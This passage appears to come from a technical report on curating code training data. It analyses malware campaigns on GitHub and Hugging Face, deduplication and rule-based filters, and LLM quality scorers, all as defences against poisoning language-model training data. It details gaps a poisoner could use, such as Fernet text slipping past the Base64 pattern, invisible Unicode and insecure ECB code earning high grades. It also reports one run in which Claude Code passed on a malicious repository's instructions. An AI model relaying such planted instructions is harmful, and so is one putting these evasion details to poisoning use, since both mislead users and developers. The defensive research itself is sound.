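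One account in the FakeGit campaign had a name that differed from an established developer's by a single character, and its profile closely copied the real one. Public directories of AI add-ons carried more than 600 listings for the campaign's repositories, so a listing is poor evidence that anyone has checked a project. The six examples for which Island gives star counts had between 5 and 90 stars. All six would meet a five-star threshold, and five would meet a ten-star one.

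AI assistants recommended these repositories only some of the time. In one run, Claude Code passed on instructions from one of the repositories, but in others it inspected the repository more closely and refused to recommend it. A curator who uses a model to vet repositories should therefore have it read the files as well as the README, and check how often its verdict changes between runs.

Arctic Wolf's *Malicious GitHub Campaign* describes pages that began appearing on 26 June 2026 and imitated security companies, banking apps and other software brands. The pages spread a password stealer closely related to BoryptGrab, which Trend Micro's *New BoryptGrab Stealer Targets Windows Users via Deceptive GitHub Pages* had described that March. All the brands shared one download page, which took the brand's name from the web address and inserted it into the text. The server changed the malware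 archive about every 60 seconds, so a list of known file fingerprints would soon have been outdated.

RepoGhost came closer to what a poisoner would need, because it hid malicious code in an ordinary Python script. Antipov (2026) reports in *Вредоносный код спрятали среди ИИ, крипты и эксплойтов* that researchers at Avyukt Security discovered it while looking for a working exploit for a recent vulnerability. One repository was presented as containing such an exploit and had detailed documentation, but its code was unrelated to the vulnerability. Most of the code came from another project, probably to make the repository look more substantial.

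That repository had 313 stars and 39 forks, enough to meet the star and fork minimums in *Seed-Coder*'s commit rule. Its ratio of 125 forks per 1,000 stars is within the range that ai.rud.is gives for genuine projects, so that check would not have caught it either. Near-deduplication could have matched the borrowed files to their source if the attackers had left them mostly unchanged.

At the end of November 2026, attackers posted thousands of pages on GitHub and Hugging Face offering cheats and bots for computer games. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found 1,559 repositories on GitHub and 3,501 linked app pages on Hugging Face. The GitHub accounts were created in mid-November and gave each other about 340,000 stars. GitHub had already removed some 500 repositories from an earlier wave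 when the attackers put up the newest batch overnight, adding about one repository every half minute for 11 hours. Hugging Face then blocked the pages that JFrog had identified. As of 2 December, Antipov had no confirmation that GitHub had removed the whole new batch.

| Campaign | Scale | Known lifetime | Evidence of AI-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartLoader lures, 2025 | No total published | Not stated | READMEs that Trend Micro attributes to AI because of their style |
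| FakeGit | About 7,600 repositories from 6,600 profiles | AI-themed wave grew in March 2026 and peaked in April | None in Island's report |
| BoryptGrab lures, 2026 | At least 292 repositories | From 26 June; 78 still active when Arctic Wolf analysed them | The marketing text was copied |
| RepoGhost | 52 repositories | Activity from November 2025 to at least June 2026 | None in Antipov's account |
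| Game-cheat flood | 1,559 repositories from 1,557 accounts, plus 3,501 Hugging Face pages | First traces on 25 November 2026; about 500 repositories gone within days | None in Antipov's account |

The attackers in these reports wanted people to run their programs, most of which stole passwords, browser sessions or cryptocurrency. None of the reports describes a fabricated repository meant to influence a model's training.

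### How researchers decide that AI wrote the text

Headlines overstate the evidence of AI authorship. Trend Micro based its judgement on heavy use of emoji, unnatural phrasing, a logo with a link and a very structured layout. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but Trend Micro gives no error rate, and many people use emoji in their READMEs. *The rise of malicious repositories on GitHub* reports finding more than 100 repositories and describes some of them as completely generated by language models.

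Text left over from a conversation with a model is better evidence. CryptoSlate's *Malicious GitHub repositories deploying hidden attacks on crypto wallets*, an account of research by Kaspersky, advises developers to look for leftover instructions or responses, as well as verbose and formulaic writing. Searching for leftover text takes little effort, but an honest developer in a hurry can leave it behind too.

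In one case, an attacker's AI agent identified itself by accident. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake language model that appeared on Hugging Face on 24 November with a password stealer in its files. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the stealer ran on the machine that had made it and sent the data it found back to Hugging Face. The data exposed an agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, and its access key. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day. Leaked data of this kind is much stronger evidence than writing style, but researchers can't expect attackers to make that mistake often.

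### What language models change

Before language models, an attacker who wanted hundreds of projects usually had to reuse a template. The Ghost Network did this in 2024, when it published the same page for TikTok, YouTube, Twitch and Instagram with little more than the name changed. Near-deduplication handles such pages well. Suppose a README has 200 tokens, and the name appears in five separate places. Changing it replaces 25 of the 196 distinct 5-grams, so

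J = 171 / 221 ≈ 0.77

The Stack v3 groups pages whose similarity is above its 0.7 threshold. If a language model writes each README from scratch and two of them share only 20 of their 372 distinct 5-grams, their similarity is about 0.05 and both survive. The same applies to code, so an attacker who publishes 10,000 separately written files could get all of them through a deduplication stage that would have reduced 10,000 copies to one.

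Fabricated repositories are also cheap to write. Generating 250 repositories, each with 20 files of 1,000 tokens, would take 5 million tokens and cost $50 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Buying enough fake stars to get them all past a ten-star threshold would have cost more, at least $600 at the 2024 prices that He and colleagues found.

Language models can also produce much of what a curator might take as evidence of real work. Each task that Fu and colleagues collected needed a working project with a believable bug, but a model can now write the program, bug, tests and fix, along with a separate message for each of a hundred commits. CryptoSlate reports that attackers have already used AI to inflate commit histories.

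Some requirements are harder to fake with generated text. An attacker can't use it to change the creation date that GitHub records for a repository, and must still get stars and forks from other accounts.

A language model also can't vary the part of the poisoned files that the attack depends on. Files meant to make a trained model recommend a certain package have to name that package, and files meant to teach it a bad habit, such as choosing a weak encryption mode, all have to demonstrate that habit. The similarity remains even when variable names and comments differ, but a curator has to look at what the code does to find it.

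### Why a detector of AI text is not enough

Many honest developers use language models to write code and documentation, so AI-written text says little about intent. This would be true even if a detector never made a mistake. Let π be the share of new repositories that an attacker fabricated, and q the share of honest ones with AI-written text. If all the fabricated repositories contain AI-written text and the detector is perfect, then

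P(fabricated | flagged) = π / (π + (1 − π)q)

Suppose one repository in 1,000 is fabricated and 30% of honest ones contain AI-written text. Among a million new repositories, the detector would flag all 1,000 fabricated ones and 299,700 honest ones. Only about one flagged repository in 300 would be fabricated, and removing every flagged repository would discard about 30% of the new repositories.

If a share q of honest projects contain AI-written text, a flag from a perfect detector of such text multiplies the odds that a repository belongs to an attacker by at most 1/q. When q is 30%, that factor is 3.3. If q rises to 80%, the factor falls to 1.25, and the detector becomes almost useless for finding attackers. A real detector would do worse, because it would also miss some AI-written text and flag some that people wrote.

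Attackers can also avoid detection by copying existing material. The BoryptGrab lures used copied marketing text, and RepoGhost padded its fake exploit with another project's code, so a detector of AI writing would not have been especially likely to flag either. Such a detector may still help a curator who wants to limit generated text in a corpus for other reasons, such as keeping the code varied.

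### What links a set of repositories

It is more useful to check whether repositories that should be independent have too much in common. The campaigns left four main kinds of trace, and a poisoner could avoid some of them.

In the flood of game-cheat repositories, almost every repository had its own account, but the accounts were all a few weeks old and starred each other's projects. Each account starred an average of about 218 of the network's repositories, or one in seven. Independent developers with new projects would rarely do that. Curators can no longer see this pattern themselves because GitHub has restricted the lists of stargazers, but they can still compare the ages of the accounts that own the repositories.

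Account age doesn't help if the attacker uses someone else's account. The 175 Hugging Face accounts in the same campaign mostly dated from 2025, and JFrog suspected that the attackers had hijacked some of them. Terefos also found compromised accounts in the Ghost Network. A long-dormant account that suddenly publishes 20 projects may be as suspicious as a new one.

The flood added about two repositories a minute, less than 1% of the roughly 230 that GitHub normally gains. A curator would not notice this in the total and has to look for bursts within narrower groups, such as new accounts that publish projects with the same file layout. The timing of later updates can also link repositories. HEAL Security reports that the 109 SmartLoader repositories found by Fielenbach, most of them copies, changed in batches whenever the attackers replaced their download links. However, a programming class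 that publishes its homework on the same evening can produce a similar pattern.

Repositories made from one template may have the same files in the same folders, the same order of headings or the same small mistake, even when their wording differs. Arctic Wolf found six of the BoryptGrab servers because their pages all used one title format. A curator can compare lists of file names and headings without reading the text, but should first exclude layouts that common project generators produce. An attacker can ask a language model to vary the layout, so a shared layout is becoming a less dependable sign.

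Some generated projects contradict themselves. *The rise of malicious repositories on GitHub* mentions software supposedly for macOS and Linux whose only downloads were Windows programs. Such contradictions can help a curator choose which repositories to examine, although an attacker can easily correct them.

**Infrastructure.** Shared web addresses and servers were among the best clues in these investigations. The 292 BoryptGrab repositories, for example, depended on about 20 domains that distributed the malware. A poisoner may not need any such infrastructure, so finding no shared domains would not show that a set of repositories was harmless. The search is still worth running because it can find malware and attempts to teach a model a particular web address.

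Shared code or tools do not prove that one person runs all the repositories. Arctic Wolf did not attribute the campaign it described to the people behind earlier BoryptGrab infections, because criminals sell and share the same malware. A curator can be less strict about attribution, since they only have to decide whether to leave a group of repositories out of a dataset.

### Checking groups during a crawl

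A minimum age is the simplest protection against a sudden flood of fabricated repositories. A curator who accepted only repositories at least 90 days old would have excluded the entire game-cheat campaign. The dataset would also contain fewer new projects, which matters if the model has to know recent libraries. RepoGhost had been active for months, so the rule would not have excluded its older repositories, and a patient poisoner could wait 90 days. The delay would still give GitHub more time to find and delete such repositories.

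Public counts can also help a little. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* describes nine fake projects that new accounts published within two hours on 30 November 2026. It recommends looking for repositories with hundreds of stars but no watchers (users who subscribe to updates). This check is easy, but it will mostly catch careless attackers, because the Ghost Network's accounts already watched repositories as well as starring them.

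A curator can group repositories that share several traces, such as account age, creation time and file layout, and have someone read a random sample from each large group. Ten repositories may be enough for a first decision, because if half the group were genuine, the chance of all ten being fabricated would be about one in 1,000. If the sample is mixed, one of the shared traces probably has an innocent cause, and the curator needs to split the group or examine its members individually.

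A curator whose crawl covers spring 2026 can test this grouping against Island's full published list of malicious repositories. The curator would run the grouping without the list, then count how many of the listed repositories ended up in suspicious groups. The test should ignore download links, because someone poisoning training data might not use any, and the grouping would then have to rely on the remaining traces.

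## Setting rule-based content filters

Files that survive deduplication usually also have to pass a set of fixed rules about their text. The rules need little enough computation to run on billions of files, and a curator can see exactly why a file failed. They are meant to keep data dumps, machine-generated code and other clutter out of the training set. They also happen to remove some malware, which makes it easy to overrate them as a defence against poisoning.

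### What each rule is for

In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) developed many of the rules still in use. They asked 18 volunteers to look through samples of files with 300 different extensions and judge whether each file looked like normal code written by people, as opposed to text, data or a single long line of generated code. The resulting rules, like the volunteers' judgments, are based on how a file looks.

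The team introduced the test for letters because some MATLAB files stored large arrays of numbers. The test also flagged many genuine Assembly files, so the team checked the 25 extensions it flagged most often by hand before deciding where to apply it. After the volunteers' review, the team dropped the long-line rule for 27 extensions.

The Stack v3 uses nearly the same rules as its predecessor, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) gives the exact definitions. Base64, listed in the table, encodes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

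| Rule | A file fails if | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Under 25% of its characters are alphabetic (letters and digits count for Assembly) | Numbers stored as code |
| Line length | Its lines average over 100 characters, or any line exceeds 1,000; data and markup formats are exempt | Data and generated code |
| Encoded text | It has a stretch of Base64, hexadecimal or Unicode codes over 1,024 characters long, or such stretches fill over half of it | Embedded data |
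| Generation markers | Its first five lines contain a phrase such as "auto-generated" | Output of code generators |
| Size | It has over 100,000 lines, or over 512 in formats such as JSON and YAML | Data dumps |
| Visible text (HTML only) | It has under 100 visible characters, or they make up under 20% of the file | Boilerplate and links |

These rules remove very little ordinary source code. In the StarCoder data, filtering removed about 70% of JSON files and 65% of HTML files, but only 1% of C files and 0.4% of Java files. The figures for HTML, C and Java also include files that the team dropped because they overlapped with test problems. A poisoned file that resembles average Java code therefore has a baseline pass rate of more than 99%.

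*UltraData-Code* uses many of the same thresholds and adds others, such as a minimum of 30 characters and two lines for most formats. Its first content checks assess "textual usability rather than compilation or semantic correctness". The cleaning stage that follows kept 7.1 billion of 7.8 billion files. About 137 million files, a fifth of those removed, were dropped because of generation markers.

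### Syntax checks and hand-written rules

Some pipelines also check whether the code is valid. *Seed-Coder* used parsers such as Tree-sitter to discard files with syntax errors. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) combined a compiler, a quality model and a set of fixed rules.

A syntax check would probably have rejected the gibberish documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments if somebody had submitted them as source files. It does little against working malware, which has to parse in order to run. It wouldn't have stopped Schuster and colleagues' poisoned files either, because their syntax was still correct.

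Huang and colleagues took hand-written rules much further. Their OpenCoder pipeline has more than 130, compared with about 15 for each of the first two versions of The Stack. Some apply to any text, some to all code, and some to just one of eight languages. Their published examples include these:

| A file fails if | Reason |
|---|---|
| Over 40% of its characters are hexadecimal | It contains little program logic |
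| Over 1% of its lines are placeholders such as "TODO" | A model may learn to write placeholders instead of code |
| Over 40% of its lines contain an "assert" statement | Test files tend to be simple and repetitive |
| It is in Python and has more than one function per five lines | The functions may be too simple or badly formatted |
| It is in Python and over 30% of its lines are imports | It contains little program logic |
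| It is in Python and does not parse | It has syntax errors |

At a 1% threshold, the placeholder rule would reject any file with fewer than 100 lines that contains even one "TODO". A careful 80-line module would fail because its author left a note about a future improvement.

To tune the thresholds, Huang and colleagues chose rough values for all the rules, then examined the files that only one rule had removed. They refined the rule's threshold if it worked as intended and discarded the rule if it didn't. They also measured how well a language model could predict a sample of the remaining files, and read the most and least predictable ones. This is a good way to find clutter, but harmful code that looks ordinary would probably fall between those extremes, among the files they didn't read.

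### Three test files

Three invented Python files show what these rules can and cannot remove:

- **The loader** has 29 lines of about 40 characters each and one line of 6,000 characters, almost all of it an encrypted program. The other lines decrypt that program and run it.
- **The downloader** has eight short lines, three of them imports. It fetches a file from a web address and starts it.
- **The cipher function** takes up a 40-line file with clear names, a helpful description and two imports. It does what the description promises, but it encrypts data with ECB, the outdated mode from Schuster and colleagues' experiment.

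| Rule | Loader | Downloader | Cipher function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Line length | Fails: average 239, longest 6,000 | Passes | Passes |
| Encoded text | Fails if the program is in standard Base64 | Passes | Passes |
| Generation markers and size | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Syntax | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| OpenCoder's import limit | Passes | Fails: 38% | Passes: 5% |

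The loader passes the letters rule because about four-fifths of Base64 text is letters, but its long line makes it detectable. Real malware can often be detected the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Banana Squad’s Stealthy GitHub Malware Campaign Targets Devs* describes Python files that concealed their code with Base64, hexadecimal and Fernet, an encryption format.

The encoded-text rule in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* would miss most Fernet text. Its pattern covers standard Base64, but Fernet uses a variant with hyphens and underscores in place of two of the usual symbols. One of these appears about every 32 characters, and the pattern needs at least 64 matching characters in a row. It would match only about 39% of a long Fernet text, with almost no chance of a single match longer than 1,024 characters. The line-length rule would still remove the loader, but curators should add the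 two missing characters to the pattern.

Some attackers hide a command by pushing it so far to the right that a reader has to scroll sideways to see it. The example in Trend Micro's *infection techniques across supply chains and codebases* has 521 spaces before the hidden code. This padding makes the line more likely to fail the length rule, but it takes up only about half of the 1,000-character limit, so whether the line fails depends on how much code follows.

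GitVenom, the cryptocurrency theft campaign described in Securelist's *The GitVenom campaign*, used a similar trick with tabs in its Python projects. In the C, C++ and C# projects, according to CryptoSlate, the attackers put a script in Visual Studio project files. These files are normally XML, for which The Stack v2 set a line limit of 100,000 characters instead of 1,000. Hackread's *Hackers Exploit Fake GitHub Repositories to Spread GitVenom Malware* adds that the projects performed meaningless actions instead of doing what they promised, which none of the rules above tests for.

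The rules are also poorly suited to catching hidden characters. Scientific American's *Open-source software has an invisible vulnerability. Hackers have found it* reports on GlassWorm, a campaign that hid malware in invisible Unicode characters. The encoded-text rule matches written-out Unicode codes, not the characters themselves. Invisible characters do lower the share of letters, but if letters make up 65% of the visible text, the file fails only once the hidden text is 1.6 times as long as the visible text. A direct limit on invisible characters would work better.

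The downloader resembles the malware that Edri's *PyStoreRAT Intelligence Report* describes in repositories posing as development and investigation tools. These repositories contained only a few lines of code, which silently downloaded a remote file and ran it. The Stack v3's rules don't remove such a file, because they allow short, readable lines. OpenCoder's import limit removes the invented example only because the file is so short. In a 200-line program, the same three imports would be 1.5% of the lines.

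The cipher function uses ECB, a mode that reveals repeated blocks, yet it passes every filter. Changing the thresholds wouldn't help. A version that used CBC, which hides those repeats, would differ mainly in needing an extra starting value. Its line lengths, share of letters and number of imports would be almost the same, so any threshold that removed the ECB version would almost certainly remove the CBC version too.

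Ordinary mistakes pass for the same reason. *Seed-Coder* includes a well-documented function that should print a message for each temperature range. It prints "Freezing" only if the temperature is both below 0 and above 1, so it never does. The rules measure whether text looks like normal source code, and an encrypted program usually doesn't. They therefore stop crude malware by accident, but they don't catch neatly written harmful code.

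### The cost of stricter rules

Published experiments offer little guidance on tightening the thresholds. In the SantaCoder experiment, the filters on comments and on characters per token had only small or mixed effects.

The tests for *Dolma* (2024), an open training corpus, are more encouraging. Adding some of StarCoder's rules to those from RedPajama, an earlier dataset, made the model better at predicting code and improved its results on other tests. However, the added rules also filtered out repositories with few or no stars, so the result doesn't show how much the content rules contributed.

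Huang and colleagues trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on their own data and another on the training part of The Stack v2, using up to 600 billion tokens. The first learned more efficiently. But their dataset also differed in its deduplication and web text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the 130 rules either. None of these comparisons measured how much harmful code the rules removed.

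Adding rules also increases the risk of losing good files. If each rule removed one good file in 1,000, independently of the others, 15 rules would remove 1.5% of good files and 130 would remove 12%. Most of the good files lost would contain unusual code.

*Seed-Coder* argues that hand-written rules can conflict, take a lot of work to maintain across languages, and reflect their authors' tastes. One curator may keep a class template with long comments because it explains the code, while another may drop it because it contains too little code. These are reasonable objections to using 130 rules to judge quality, but they matter less for a few loose rules that remove obvious data files.

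Before tightening a threshold, a curator can test it on the full version of The Stack v3, which includes files from before the quality rules ran. The files that only the stricter setting removes are the most informative to read. The curator should also run known harmful files through both settings. If the pass rate for those files doesn't change, the only reason to adopt the stricter setting is that it improves data quality.

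### Published thresholds and better use of the results

Many thresholds are public, and fixed rules give the same result every time, so an attacker can check whether a file will pass before uploading it. Many teams also reuse StarCoder's rules, as *MidTool* does, so a file that meets them has a good chance of passing the filters in several pipelines.

Keeping the thresholds secret would mainly help against awkward files such as the loader. An attacker with a neat cipher function has little use for the exact numbers, since more than 99% of Java files in the StarCoder data passed without their authors trying to meet any threshold. Secrecy would also make it harder for other researchers to reproduce the dataset or find gaps like the one with Fernet. Publishing the rules seems worth the small advantage it gives attackers.

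Curators can also use the rules to find malicious repositories if they record which files fail and why. The rules remove single files, so when a malicious loader fails, the rest of its repository stays in the dataset and may include a plain downloader. If a program file fails the encoded-text rule, the whole repository is worth scanning for malware. Many of these files will be harmless, with only an icon or a font stored in the code.

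The scan should run on the original text, before any cleaning. *UltraData-Code* rejects files with very large encoded passages, but in many formats it rewrites smaller Base64 passages and keeps the file. This could remove a hidden program but leave the lines that decode and run it. A model could still learn from those lines, and a scanner given only the cleaned file would have less evidence of the hidden program.

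Applying the rules before the tie-break would also stop a copy that fails them from displacing its original. Huang and colleagues recommend filtering as late as possible because they adjust the thresholds often. But their pipeline calculates each file's scores separately from applying the thresholds, so a curator could calculate the scores early and let only files that pass enter the tie-break. If a threshold changed, the pipeline would have to repeat the tie-break but not the much slower search for duplicates.

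## Scoring files with a learned quality classifier

Fixed rules can't distinguish a cipher function that uses a weak encryption mode from one that uses a sound mode, but a language model might. Many curators now use language models to grade files. However, the grading instructions mostly concern style, and the model that scores the full corpus is usually a small one trained to imitate a larger one.

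### Why curators train a small scorer

*UltraData-Code* cites phi-1, a code model from 2023, as an early case of using language models to judge whether code is educational. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (Fujii, Tajima and colleagues, 2025) explains that the curators of the Stack-Edu dataset later did this for 15 programming languages. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 500,000 pieces of code from 0 to 5, then trained a classifier for each language on the grades. They kept code that scored at least 3, which came to 125 billion of about 450 billion tokens.

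The classifiers had an F1 score above 0.7 for most languages. F1 combines precision, the share of kept files that are good, with recall, the share of good files that are kept. If both were 0.7, the large model would have rejected three in ten of the files that the classifier kept.

Fujii and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct instead of a small classifier to grade 20.8 million Python files. This took 19,477 H100 GPU-hours, or 3.4 GPU-seconds per file. At that rate, grading a billion files would take a thousand GPUs 39 days. Removing files with grades below 6 improved the trained model's scores on function-writing tests by less than one point, so the team dropped this step.

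### How the Seed-Coder scorer works

The *Seed-Coder* report describes in full how ByteDance built its scorer. Deduplication and syntax checks had already cut the raw GitHub data by about 98%. The team then drew a random sample of 222,066 files from common languages, including about 27,000 in Python and 7,000 to 10,000 in each of 20 other languages and text formats.

DeepSeek-V2-Chat then graded each file for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. It had to explain its assessment before giving an overall grade from 1 to 10, or 0 for files such as data dumps and generated code. The team kept only the grades.

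The scorer is a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, adapted to output a number instead of text. The team trained it for one pass over the graded files to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and DeepSeek's grade. They then scored all the GitHub files and dropped roughly the lowest tenth, leaving about a trillion unique tokens. Because the scorer predicts a grade rather than a pass or fail, the team could change the cutoff without retraining it.

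### How accurate are the scores?

Before choosing DeepSeek-V2-Chat, ByteDance compared its grades with those from GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-33B. The three models' grades largely matched, both on individual files and in their overall distribution, with small differences over which files received a zero. This suggests that the grades depend more on the prompt than on the model. But all three models would tend to miss anything the prompt leaves out, so their agreement doesn't show that the grades are right.

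The appendix of *Seed-Coder* also reports how closely the small scorer matched DeepSeek's grades on 1,178 test files. The average error was 0.91 points. The team also calculated the average error for each grade and then averaged those 11 figures:

balanced error = (e₀ + e₁ + … + e₁₀) / 11 = 1.37

Here e₀ is the average error on files that DeepSeek graded 0, and so on. The balanced error is higher because the scorer did worse on less common grades. The scorer still had trouble with files that should have received a zero.

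An error of 0.91 matters most near the cutoff. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a file that DeepSeek would score one point below the cutoff has about a 19% chance of passing, and a file two points below has a 4% chance. As with other filters, files written to one pattern would probably pass or fail together.

Both checks compare one model's grades with another's. Neither measures how the scorer treats harmful code.

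### How UltraData-Code selects algorithms

The second tier of *UltraData-Code* selects mainly for algorithmic content, meaning computation or problem-solving that a reader can follow from the file alone. An embedding model first turns each file into 1,024 numbers that represent its content. This happens only once per file, and three small neural networks then use the same numbers:

- **The role classifier** assigns the file to one of seven groups: algorithms, web services, tools, data processing, tests, configuration, or files to exclude. It learned from 50,000 files per language, most of them labelled by Gemini 2.5 Flash.
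- **The relevance classifier** gives a score from 0 to 1 for algorithmic content. Its positive training examples were files with the algorithm role and others with functions, libraries or patterns typical of algorithms.
- **The quality scorer** predicts a grade from 0 to 10. It learned from grades that the model gpt-oss-20b gave using Seed-Coder's prompt.

The quality scorer handles zeros separately, which makes sense given the trouble they caused ByteDance's scorer:

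quality = (1 − p₀) × (1 + q₁ + q₂ + … + q₉)

Here p₀ is the predicted chance of a zero, and each qⱼ is the predicted chance that a non-zero grade is above j. If p₀ is 10% and the nine qⱼ values add up to 5.5, the quality score is 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.85.

The selection rule then combines the three results:

keep = [role is not "exclude"] × [relevance ≥ t] × [quality ≥ 3]

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a file must meet all three. The threshold t is 0.85 for Python. A Python file with a relevance of 0.80 is dropped even if its quality is 9, while one with a relevance of 0.90 needs a quality of only 3.

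The developers chose the threshold t for each language by trying values from 0.50 to 0.85. They required at least 85% of the files above the threshold to be positive examples according to the training labels, and at least 80% of files with the algorithm role to pass. Python's threshold is 0.85, the strictest value they tried, and it matches the 85% requirement only by coincidence.

The rule kept about 12% of the files in 11 languages, or roughly 400 billion tokens. To test it, the developers took a model with about 1 billion parameters, already trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 10 billion tokens of either selected or unselected code. The table shows its average score on four sets of Python problems.

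| Selection of Python files | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 25.22 |
| Quality only | 24.03 |
| Relevance only | 37.14 |
| Relevance and quality | 36.79 |
| Relevance and role | 38.30 |
| All three | 43.13 |

In the test with all 11 languages, selection raised the Python score from 23.62 to 31.42 and the average for the other ten from 15.25 to 20.38. With 100 billion tokens of training, the Python score rose from 26.97 to 46.95.

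Most of the gain comes from relevance. Selecting files by quality score alone did slightly worse than no selection, but this was a weak test because 92.26% of Python files meet the quality minimum. A stricter set of high-quality files from another project, chosen with the same prompt, scored 30.49, though it also came from different source data. Adding the quality minimum helped only when the role classifier had already removed unsuitable files. The table has one result per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

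The solutions to the test problems are also short functions that perform a well-defined task, which is the kind of code the relevance classifier scores highly. The results are good evidence that selecting algorithmic code improves performance on such problems. They provide little evidence about other programming work and none about whether the selected code is safe.

The relevance classifier also uses the file's path because folder names often indicate what a file is for, but the repository's publisher chooses those names and could use them to manipulate the score. File length also matters. When grading the training examples, gpt-oss-20b saw at most 8,000 characters, and the embedding covers only the first 8,192 tokens of a file, so a harmful line after that point would not affect any of the three scores. The average selected Python file has about 1,400 tokens, so this affects relatively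 few files, and a curator could score long ones in several parts.

### What the grading prompts reward

*Seed-Coder* includes its full prompt, so each criterion can be checked against the cipher function from the previous section, a tidy 40-line file that uses the insecure ECB mode. The last column is based on reading the prompt, not on a test.

| Criterion | What raises the grade | The cipher function |
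|---|---|---|
| Readability | Comments, descriptions of functions, consistent formatting, good names | Meets it |
| Modularity | Short functions that each do one clear task | Meets it |
| Clarity | Little repetition, few leftover debugging lines, clear intentions | Meets it |
| Reusability | No syntax or logical errors, little hard-coded data, complete functionality | Meets it, unless the grader treats ECB as an error |
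| Rules for a zero | Avoiding configuration, data, trivial logic and generated code | Avoids them all |

The prompt contains no criterion for security or for the accuracy of comments. The closest criterion is that code have no logical errors. A careful grader could use it to mark down a function that doesn't match its description, but the prompt doesn't require comparing the two. ECB code that encrypts and decrypts correctly also has no logical error in the usual sense.

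Fujii and colleagues used a prompt with ten questions. Two are about comments, two are about formatting, and the rest cover things like names, type annotations and error handling. None is about security or whether the comments are true. One question is whether comments give "context and rationale", which a false comment can also do.

The Python role prompt in *UltraData-Code* is used to classify files only by their purpose. It defines the excluded group partly as code that people didn't write, but the signs it lists are mostly markers such as "DO NOT EDIT", known generated files and empty files. A fake project written by a language model would usually have none of these signs.

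A grader might still lower the grade of obvious malware without being told to, but experiments would have to confirm this, and the small scorer would also have to learn to do it. If a security flaw lowered a file's score by one point on a ten-point scale, the difference would be about the size of the scorer's average error. ByteDance kept only the number, so the explanation that mentioned the flaw would be lost. Saving the explanations would at least let a curator search them for mentions of security.

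ByteDance found signs that its grading of web pages favoured presentation over content. Documentation and shopping sites got higher grades because of their standard formatting, while forums got lower ones despite valuable discussions. The team corrected for this by setting separate thresholds and sampling rates for different kinds of site. Code classifiers may similarly score a polished file from an unknown account above a messy but correct one from an experienced developer. Separate thresholds for different kinds of program wouldn't help much, since both files could be the same kind.

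Curators can score more than style. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* grades web documents on factual accuracy and safety, among other things. For code, a separate security score would work better than adding security to the criteria in the same prompt, because in a single overall grade, neat formatting can offset a dangerous function.

### How scores sort files into tiers

Many pipelines use quality scores to decide how to use a file, as well as whether to keep it. The code scorer in *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, for example, separates files into medium and high quality. It was trained on grades from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which graded each file ten times. The team kept the lowest of the ten grades to reduce the effect of random variation.

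Taking the lowest of the ten grades also helps catch flaws that the grader detects only some of the time. If the grader detects a flaw in one reading out of five and lowers the grade when it does, a single reading would miss the flaw 80% of the time, but all ten would miss it only 11% of the time. This helps only with flaws that the grader can detect and would penalise, and the small scorer still has to learn from the resulting grades.

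Some filtering rules removed too much code, so the team also moved them to the scoring stage. This keeps good files with unusual features, but makes file selection depend more on the score.

*State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), a report from Infosys, sorts code from The Stack v2 into high, medium and low quality. It combines Stack-Edu's classifier with another model's ratings and with simple measures such as the share of comments. A good score from one model is therefore not enough, but clear, well-documented code would score well on several of these measures.

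| Pipeline | Source of the grades | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Stack-Edu, as described by Fujii and colleagues | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Keeps grades of 3 or more out of 5 |
| *Seed-Coder* | DeepSeek-V2-Chat | Drops roughly the lowest tenth; helps choose data for later training |
| *JoyAI-LLM Flash* | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, lowest of ten grades | Medium from 2.5 to 6, high above 6; rewritten code must score above 7 |
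| *UltraData-Code* | gpt-oss-20b | Drops files below 3, in addition to the role and relevance tests |

### When a high score gives a file more influence

A poisoned file that reaches a top quality tier can influence a model more than one that only passes the filter. In *Seed-Coder*, quality scores helped choose about 100,000 example files from each of several sources. The team used these to train a fast text classifier, which then found about 130 billion tokens of similar material for the last trillion of the model's 6 trillion training tokens. A file chosen this way could appear in the main corpus and again near the end of training.

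The selection favoured comments a second time, because the team used high-scoring files with no comments or descriptions as examples of what the classifier should reject. A poisoned file with plenty of helpful-looking comments would therefore have an advantage at both stages.

ByteDance also used average file scores to choose whole repositories for training on long documents, so an attacker could raise a repository's average by surrounding one harmful file with many good ones. It used high-scoring snippets as starting points for the synthetic instructions and answers that trained the chat model.

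Selecting a small part of a corpus has a similar effect. *UltraData-Code* kept about 13% of its Python files. If the files are similar in length and the training budget stays the same, each remaining file gets nearly eight times as much weight. A poisoned file that passes the filter therefore gains influence because ordinary code was removed.

The developers had a language model turn 81.3 million of the files with the algorithm role into programming exercises with solutions, which made up half of the training tokens in the main experiments. A flaw in the original file could carry over into the exercise, although the model might also correct it. The developers checked that each output contained the four required parts, and 99.95% did, but this format check wouldn't catch an insecure solution.

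The files that score highest aren't always the ones a dataset uses most. The Swallow Project's *swallow code math* (2025) describes how its team built SwallowCode-v2. They used Seed-Coder's prompt to sort files into high, medium and low quality, then had a larger model rewrite files from the top two groups. Training on the rewritten medium-quality files gave better results than using the high-quality ones. The final dataset therefore consists mostly of rewritten medium-quality files, and an attacker who aimed for the highest grade could have failed to get files into it.

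Rewriting a poisoned file could also remove an exact phrase that a backdoor depends on, or give a bad practice a clearer explanation. The two rewriting prompts that Fujii and colleagues published for the first version of SwallowCode include instructions to write clear, efficient code but none about security, so the curator would have to check the output for security problems.

### When pipelines share a standard

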